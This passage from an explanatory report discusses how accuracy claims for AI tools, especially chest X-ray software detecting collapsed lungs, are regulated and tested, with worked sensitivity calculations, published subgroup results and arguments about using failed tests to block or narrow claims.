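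The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has brought several cases over false claims about AI, but they mostly concern whether a company used AI at all. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 to settle charges that they had misrepresented their use of AI. In January 2025 the SEC found that Presto Automation had misled investors about software that took drive-through orders, most of which needed human help.

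In April 2025, the SEC and federal prosecutors announced charges against Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, over a checkable figure. They allege that he told investors the app completed more than 90% of purchases automatically, when the true rate was close to zero and contractors were entering the orders by hand.

None of these cases needed a test on unfamiliar data, because records of who did the work were enough. A subtler case could need one. Suppose a company tells investors that its tool correctly reads 99.9% of figures in scanned accounts, but its own tests on customers' scans show 95%. The SEC would have to prove that the statement was misleading and important to investors and, for the most serious charges, that the company knew it was misleading or was reckless. The internal tests would be evidence of both the tool's accuracy and what the company knew.

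In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that investors can't sue under the main anti-fraud rule over a pure omission, but can if the omission makes another statement misleading. A company that doesn't disclose a failed test may therefore be safe under that rule if it publishes no accuracy figure, but it takes more risk if it publishes only its best one.

Investment advisers face a stricter rule in their advertising. They need a reasonable basis for believing they can substantiate any material statement of fact if the SEC asks. An adviser that says its software reads company accounts more accurately than analysts should therefore have the comparison on file before it advertises the claim.

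### Models inside banks

Bank supervisors focus more on what the bank has checked than on what the vendor claims. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency set out the standard approach in 2011, in guidance known as SR 11-7. They asked banks to have people who didn't build a model examine its design, monitor its results and compare its outputs with real outcomes. A bank that buys a model should get test results from the vendor and validate its own use of the model.

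The guidance comes closer to recommending an out-of-distribution test than the advertising or securities cases do. It advised testing models in a variety of conditions, including some outside the range of ordinary expectations, and identifying the situations in which a model becomes unreliable. This advice was written with market conditions in mind, but for a tool that reads scanned accounts, the equivalent would be creased pages and unfamiliar layouts.

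The guidance isn't law and sets no passing score. The 2011 version predates vision-language models by about a decade, so a bank that plans to use one should confirm with its supervisor which version applies and whether it covers generative AI. Even if it doesn't, the bank bears the loss if a tool misreads a borrower's debt, so it still has good reason to test the tool on the bank's own documents.

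## When a failed test should block, narrow or leave a claim standing

The FDA and the EU's AI Act leave the pass mark largely to the manufacturer, and neither sets out in detail what should happen to an accuracy claim when a product fails on one kind of image. A fair decision depends on what the company claimed and on where, how often and how badly the product fails. Hardly any product would pass if every failure blocked the claim, but if only the average counted, a company could hide poor results for the patients its product serves worst.

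### Writing a claim that a test can refute

Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020), in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, define verifiable claims as falsifiable statements that people can assess with evidence and arguments. They complain that claims about AI development are often too vague for that. A claim about an image reader is precise enough if it states the task, the inputs, the population, the level of performance and the fallback, meaning what happens to images the system can't handle. For software that detects collapsed lungs, it might read:

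> On frontal chest X-rays of adults in the emergency department and intensive care unit, version 3 flags at least 90% of patients with a collapsed lung and clears at least 90% of patients without one, judged by CT. It sends films it can't read to a radiologist, who reads them within 30 minutes.

Each part of the claim rules out an excuse for a failed test. If the claim didn't mention inputs, the maker could dismiss a failure on portable films by saying the claim was never meant to include them.

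The required performance level has to cover false alarms as well as misses. *Evaluating AI Models for Pneumothorax Detection on Chest Radiographs* compared two general AI models on 2,000 public X-rays, half of which showed a pneumothorax (collapsed lung). One model detected 88% of the cases, but only 55% of its alarms were correct, so it also flagged about 72% of the X-rays without a pneumothorax. The other detected 57% of the cases and flagged about 29% of the X-rays without one. A claim based only on sensitivity, the share of cases detected, would make the first model look far better than it is.

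To connect such a claim with its evidence, Brundage and colleagues describe a framework common in the aviation, nuclear and defence industries, called claims, arguments and evidence. The main claim depends on smaller subclaims, evidence supports each subclaim, and an argument explains why the evidence is relevant. A claim that someone asserts without justification is an assumption. The lung claim depends on at least five subclaims:

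1. The software meets both 90% levels on the films it accepts.
2. It recognises the films it can't read and returns them.
3. A radiologist reads the returned films within 30 minutes.
4. The tested patients and machines resemble the hospital's own.
5. The hospital runs the version that the tester tested.

A good test score supports only the subclaim about detection. If nobody has timed the radiologists, the 30-minute figure is an assumption, and a buyer who sees the list can ask about it.

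When the main claim is that a system is safe, engineers call the whole argument a safety case. A standard definition, quoted in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), requires a case that the system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) adds that a safety case must ultimately be about outcomes, so a developer can't just show that it used the best available tests. The lung claim falls well short of a safety case because software could meet both 90% levels and still harm patients if doctors stopped looking carefully at the films it cleared.

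### Four questions about a failure

Once the claim is in writing, the tester can ask four questions about the condition in which the product failed.

- Does the condition lie within the intended use?
- How often does it occur among the cases the claim covers?
- How bad is an error?
- Would anyone notice the error in time to correct it?

A maker can't settle the question about intended use by excluding certain images in the manual if its product still accepts them. SmartChest, a tool that flags suspected collapsed lungs, returns "NOT PROCESSED" when it receives a side view or an image of a patient outside its age range, according to the FDA's 2024 clearance file. Without such a check, the exclusion depends on staff remembering it.

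For a claim about sensitivity, the relevant frequency is the imaging condition's share of true cases, not of all images. Portable films might make up 10% of a hospital's chest X-rays but 30% of its X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung, because patients who need portable films are sicker.

Whether anyone would notice an error depends on what it looks like. A clerk will probably spot a blank revenue field, but a plausible wrong figure may go straight into a report. The table shows how the answers lead to a decision.

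| What the tester finds | Decision | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The condition is outside the intended use, and the product rejects such images | Leave the claim alone | Lung software for adults fails on children's X-rays, which it refuses to process |
| The failures bring the overall result below the stated level | Block the claim | A face matcher claims a 90% hit rate but finds 70% of people in blurred stills, which are half of a force's searches |
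| The overall result holds, but errors in one condition are serious and easy to miss | Exclude the condition, or require abstention if the system can recognise it | An accounts tool misreads creased pages, so it returns them to a clerk |
| Nobody knows how often the condition occurs, or the tester created it artificially | Demand field data | Lung software fails on films that a program has blurred |
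| The condition is rare, and its errors are mild or easy to notice | Leave the claim alone and publish the weakness | An accounts tool drops the pence, and a check of the totals catches it |

In the face-matching example, the claim fails even if the matcher finds everyone in the sharp stills, because the overall hit rate is then only 85%.

### The collapsed-lung example

Suppose the lung software detects 95% of collapsed lungs on standard films but only 60% on poor portable films. If poor portable films account for a share w of all collapsed lungs in the intended use, then

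overall sensitivity = (1 − w) × 95% + w × 60% = 95% − 35w percentage points.

The result falls below the claimed 90% when w is more than 5/35, or one in seven.

| Share of collapsed lungs on poor portable films | Overall sensitivity | Missed per 1,000 collapsed lungs | Of these, on poor portable films |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 93.25% | 68 | 20 |
| 15% | 89.75% | 103 | 60 |
| 30% | 84.5% | 155 | 120 |

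If poor portable films account for 15% of collapsed lungs, the overall figure is 89.75% and the claim of 90% fails. Telling those two figures apart would take tens of thousands of cases, so the decision depends on who bears the burden of proof. If the lower confidence limit must be at least 90%, the maker fails, which seems fair because the maker chose the number. The maker could instead claim 85%, which would be true as long as poor portable films accounted for less than 29% of collapsed lungs.

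At a share of 5%, the claim is true, but a buyer who sees only the 93.25% average won't know that the software misses two in five collapsed lungs on poor portable films. Many of these patients are in intensive care, where a missed collapsed lung can quickly become dangerous, especially for someone on a ventilator. If doctors rely on the software's negative results, they may not notice the error in time. The maker should exclude these films from the claim, have the software return them unread, or at least publish the 60% detection rate for them beside the average.

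Returning the films can improve the software's score much more than it helps patients. Suppose 15% of collapsed lungs are on poor portable films, and the software returns 80% of those films. Of 1,000 collapsed lungs, it then returns 120 and finds 826 of the remaining 880, so its sensitivity on accepted films rises to 93.8%. But someone still has to find the 120 it returned. In *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax* (Nakamura, Wada and colleagues, 2026), experienced intensive-care doctors found only 65.6% of collapsed lungs on X-rays of patients lying down. If radiologists did equally well on the returned films, they and the software together would find 90.4% of collapsed lungs, compared with 89.75% when the software answered every case. A better fallback for these patients might be an ultrasound scan, which systematic reviews have found more sensitive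 than an X-ray taken lying down.

The 60% may be uncertain. If it came from 50 collapsed lungs, its 95% confidence interval would run from about 46% to 72%. At a share of 15%, the overall sensitivity could then be from 87.7% to 91.6%, even if the 95% for standard films were exact. The right decision would be to collect more portable films before allowing or rejecting the claim.

### Weak groups in published results

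*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) documents a case in which a good average hid poor performance on one group of patients. A model that looked for 14 conditions on public chest X-rays had an overall AUC of 0.87 for collapsed lungs, but the AUC was 0.94 for patients who already had a chest drain and 0.77 for those who didn't. Drains were present in 80% of the test set's collapsed-lung cases, so the overall figure mostly reflected patients whom doctors had already treated.

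Nakamura and colleagues' study is a close counterpart to the invented 60%. At a Tokyo hospital, they tested CXR-AID, a commercial Fujifilm product, on X-rays of patients lying down. CT scans taken within six hours showed a collapsed lung on 114 sides of the chest and none on the other 340.

| Cases | Sensitivity | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All collapsed lungs | 61.0% | 50.6–70.4% |
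| Large (air gap over 35 mm) | 97.4% | 83.6–99.6% |
| Small (35 mm or less) | 44.9% | 33.3–57.1% |

A claim of 90% sensitivity for these films would fail. But earlier research suggests that doctors can safely observe injured patients with a gap of up to 35 mm without inserting a drain. Most of the cases the software misses are therefore less urgent, and the maker could consider a narrower claim about large lung collapses. This study wouldn't establish that claim at 90% sensitivity, because the confidence interval extends down to 83.6%. Small collapses can also get larger, particularly in patients on ventilators.

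In the same study, the software found seven of 15 collapsed lungs when the patient was poorly positioned (rotated) and 69 of 99 otherwise. Rotation was still associated with much lower odds of detection after Nakamura and colleagues adjusted for the size of the air gap and other factors. Chest drains made no clear difference. They were present in 45% of the collapsed lungs that the software found and 42% of those it missed, so a tester shouldn't assume that every product has the drain shortcut.

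Some makers have narrowed their claims in the way the decision rule suggests. EFAI PNXXR, which the FDA cleared in 2022, accepts only X-rays taken from back to front, usually with the patient standing. This excludes typical portable films, which are taken from front to back. The older product it was compared with accepts both. According to the clearance summary reproduced by Innolitics, EFAI PNXXR had 97% sensitivity and 98% specificity, and performed consistently in all subgroups. But the summary's table shows a specificity of 81% (confidence interval 66% to 91%) for a mixed group of less common X-ray machines, compared with 99% for each of the three main brands. The group was small, but the interval is low enough that the weakness looks real. A hospital with one of those machines should ask for more data.

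SmartChest's summary pools results from the two kinds of film. Its sensitivity of 92.7% is consistent with 139 detections in 150 cases. If those cases were split between the two kinds in the same proportions as the whole test set, and all 11 misses were on front-to-back films, sensitivity on those films would be about 83%. The published figures don't show whether the misses were concentrated in this way or spread evenly.

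### Why optical illusions don't settle the lung claim

A failed perception test may cast no doubt on one deployment claim but refute another. In Hou and colleagues' tests, even the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, did much worse than people on illusions and strange pictures. If a company had advertised that version as seeing "like a person", and meant that it matched people on ordinary visual tasks, the result would refute the claim.

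The result wouldn't refute a claim that the same model detects 90% of collapsed lungs. Illusions aren't part of the intended use, so they make up none of the cases and can't lower the overall sensitivity. To use the illusions as evidence against the lung claim, a critic would have to show that whatever causes a model to fail on them also causes it to miss collapsed lungs. A maker would need the same evidence to cite a good score on illusions in support of its lung claim.

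X-rays with features that can be mistaken for a collapsed lung belong in the test. In Nakamura and colleagues' study, ten of the software's 19 false alarms came from skin folds, which can resemble the edge of a collapsed lung. A set of films with skin folds would directly test the claim's specificity.

### Specifying a test suite for a gate

A test suite used to decide whether a company may make a claim needs stricter rules than one used for research. The tester has to choose the test conditions based on the intended use, not on which distortions are easy to program. Xian, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specifications*, propose listing the conditions for each task in advance. Their example for a tool that drafts reports on MRI scans includes scanners from the four largest vendors, variations in contrast and cropping, and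 common imaging faults, though the tool may refuse very poor images. Few developers test this way. Of the more than 50 biomedical models they examined, 31.4% had no robustness assessment and only 9.8% had a test on data from outside sites.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe three ways to find the groups on which a model performs poorly. Experts can list the likely groups beforehand and label them, a radiologist can look through the errors for patterns, or a program can cluster similar images and compare error rates. Experts can overlook a group, and a radiologist may not spot a rare pattern. Clustering worked well for chest drains, which were present in 17% of the high-error cluster and 84% of the low-error cluster, but it separated groups poorly on a collection of bone and joint X-rays. A tester would do well to combine the three methods on development data and then settle on the groups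 before the final test.

Each group needs enough cases for a meaningful result, as *Recommendations on test datasets for evaluating AI solutions in pathology* (2022) advises. Adding groups raises the risk of failing a good product by chance. If a good product has a 5% chance of failing in each of 20 independent groups, it has a 64% chance of failing in at least one. The tester should therefore base the decision to block on a few important groups, or confirm any failure on new cases before blocking the claim.

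A test's pass mark should use the same measure as the claim. In the FDA's 2023 file on qXR-PTX-PE, another lung product, the pass mark was an AUC above 0.95. The older product it was compared with had an AUC of 0.963 but a sensitivity of 88.9%, so software could pass and still fall short of a claim of 90% sensitivity. EFAI PNXXR's pass mark did use sensitivity, but it required only a lower confidence limit above 80%. With 182 collapsed lungs in the test, software that found about 86% of them would have passed.

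For the lung software, the rule might require a lower limit of 90% overall and an observed sensitivity of at least 80% on poor portable films. Choosing 80% is a judgement about how much harm is acceptable, and doctors should make it before anyone sees the results.

The tester should run the software itself and keep the images and correct answers hidden from the developer. Telling the developer that its software failed on portable films is useful and doesn't reveal which films. The tester also has to limit how many versions a developer can submit.

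If the product also reads text, the tester should repeat each case without the X-ray and again with an X-ray that shows the opposite finding. The product should decline to answer without the X-ray, and the opposite X-ray should usually change its answer. Software that reads only images needs a different control. To check whether it relies on chest drains to detect a collapsed lung, the tester could use a test set in which half the X-rays show a drain, both among patients with a collapsed lung and among those without, as *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) does. This exposes reliance on the drain, but it doesn't estimate the error rate in use, because real patients aren't split evenly between these groups.

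That paper used a computer program to label drains in one of its two collections, and the program's AUC was only 0.84 when checked on 60 images. The researchers kept only its most confident labels. If a test can block a deployment claim, radiologists should label the drains.

*Deep Learning-based Diagnosis and Localization of Pneumothorax on Portable Supine Chest X-ray* notes that the reported sensitivity of such X-rays for collapsed lungs ranges from 9% to 75%, so a model's sensitivity of 60% on them may not be poor, even though it is far below 95%. Comparing software with human readers is useful only if both see the same films and CT provides the correct answers. *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation* shows how a tester can combine separate sets for different purposes. One of its sets had 563 X-rays and nine human readers, another had 6,248 X-rays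 with labels for chest drains and the size of the collapse, and the third had 166 patients with CT scans taken within 90 minutes.

Brundage and colleagues recommend third-party auditing as an alternative to companies assessing their own claims, and propose a task force to work out how to conduct and fund it. Funding matters because an auditor that depends on a vendor for its next contract has a reason to be lenient. The tester should repeat the test, with some new cases, after each change to the model, prompt or image processing.

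### Arguments for and against gates

Brundage and colleagues give three reasons for making AI claims verifiable. People affected by a system deserve to be able to scrutinise its developer's claims, users and policymakers can demand higher standards once they can check those claims, and competition may otherwise push developers to neglect safety. The last reason applies well to image software. If one vendor spends a year collecting portable films and a rival advertises a higher score on standard ones, buyers who can't tell the claims apart will choose the rival's product.

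Artificial tests could, however, block useful systems. Xian and colleagues point out that images altered within a mathematical limit may not be realistic. Such tests often cover far more situations than matter in practice. They recommend concentrating tests on faults people expect to meet. Under the decision rule above, a failed artificial test leads to a request for field data, and blocks a claim only if the claim covers that exact fault.

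Even a product that fails on real images may still be useful. In Nakamura and colleagues' study, trainee doctors found 71.4% of large collapsed lungs without CXR-AID and 88.9% with it. A hospital that banned the software because it misses 39% of all collapsed lungs on these films would lose that improvement. A claim can be blocked without banning the product. The maker could drop the general accuracy figure and, once a larger study had confirmed the benefit, claim only that the software helps trainees find large collapsed lungs. Brundage and colleagues warn that when people can't verify claims, they may reject useful AI as well as trust bad AI.

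Makers also argue that human review will catch the software's mistakes. SmartChest's summary states that specialists should still interpret the films it doesn't flag, and Nakamura and colleagues say that CXR-AID should only support a doctor's judgement. Their results show why testers have to measure how well the doctor and the software perform together.

| Readers | Alone | With the software | Expected if errors were independent and readers accepted every correct alarm |
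|---|---|---|---|
| Trainees | 46.8% | 57.3% | 79% |
| Experienced doctors | 65.6% | 68.0% | 87% |

The last column assumes that the software misses 39% of cases regardless of whether the doctor sees them. The real gains were much smaller, and the experienced doctors' gain could be due to chance. Doctors and software probably miss many of the same small collapsed lungs. The doctors may also have dismissed some correct alarms, because the software's heat map doesn't show which of three kinds of abnormality it has detected. The comparison is rough because each doctor read a different selection of films, but it gives little support to a maker that relies on untested human review. The experienced doctors' specificity did rise, from 90.9% to 95.6%.

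Another objection is that outcome trials should outrank accuracy tests. This follows from the requirement in *Safety cases for frontier AI* that a safety case be about outcomes. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure changes in treatment or patients' health, so the clinical effect of the better readings remains theoretical. If a good trial shows that patients do as well or better with a product, as MASAI did for cancers missed by breast screening, a poor score on a laboratory test is a weak reason to withdraw the product.

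A trial with good patient outcomes should override a failed test only if it included enough patients in the failed condition and used the same software version and fallback as the planned deployment. A trial of 1,000 patients with collapsed lungs might include only 50 with poor portable films. That is too few to show whether those patients did worse, and the trial's average could be good even if they did. If the trial patients all had a bedside ultrasound when the X-ray was poor, the good outcome wouldn't apply to a hospital that doesn't offer one. A claim about accuracy also remains false if the software misses its stated level, however well the patients do, so the maker would have to replace it with a claim about outcomes.

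Gates also encourage developers to train for the test. Gu and colleagues argue that benchmarks shape how developers train and optimise models, so a benchmark that rewards shortcuts produces misleading progress. In a training experiment, Ghosh and colleagues found that a model's score on Percept-V can rise sharply while its scores on other visual tests barely change.

The risk that a developer will improve its score without improving its product is much smaller when the deciding test uses a fresh random sample from the intended use. A developer that responds to a failed test by training on thousands of real portable films will probably make its software better at reading them, which is what the hospital wants. The risk is greatest with artificial puzzles, so they are better suited to finding possible weaknesses than to deciding whether a company may make its claim.
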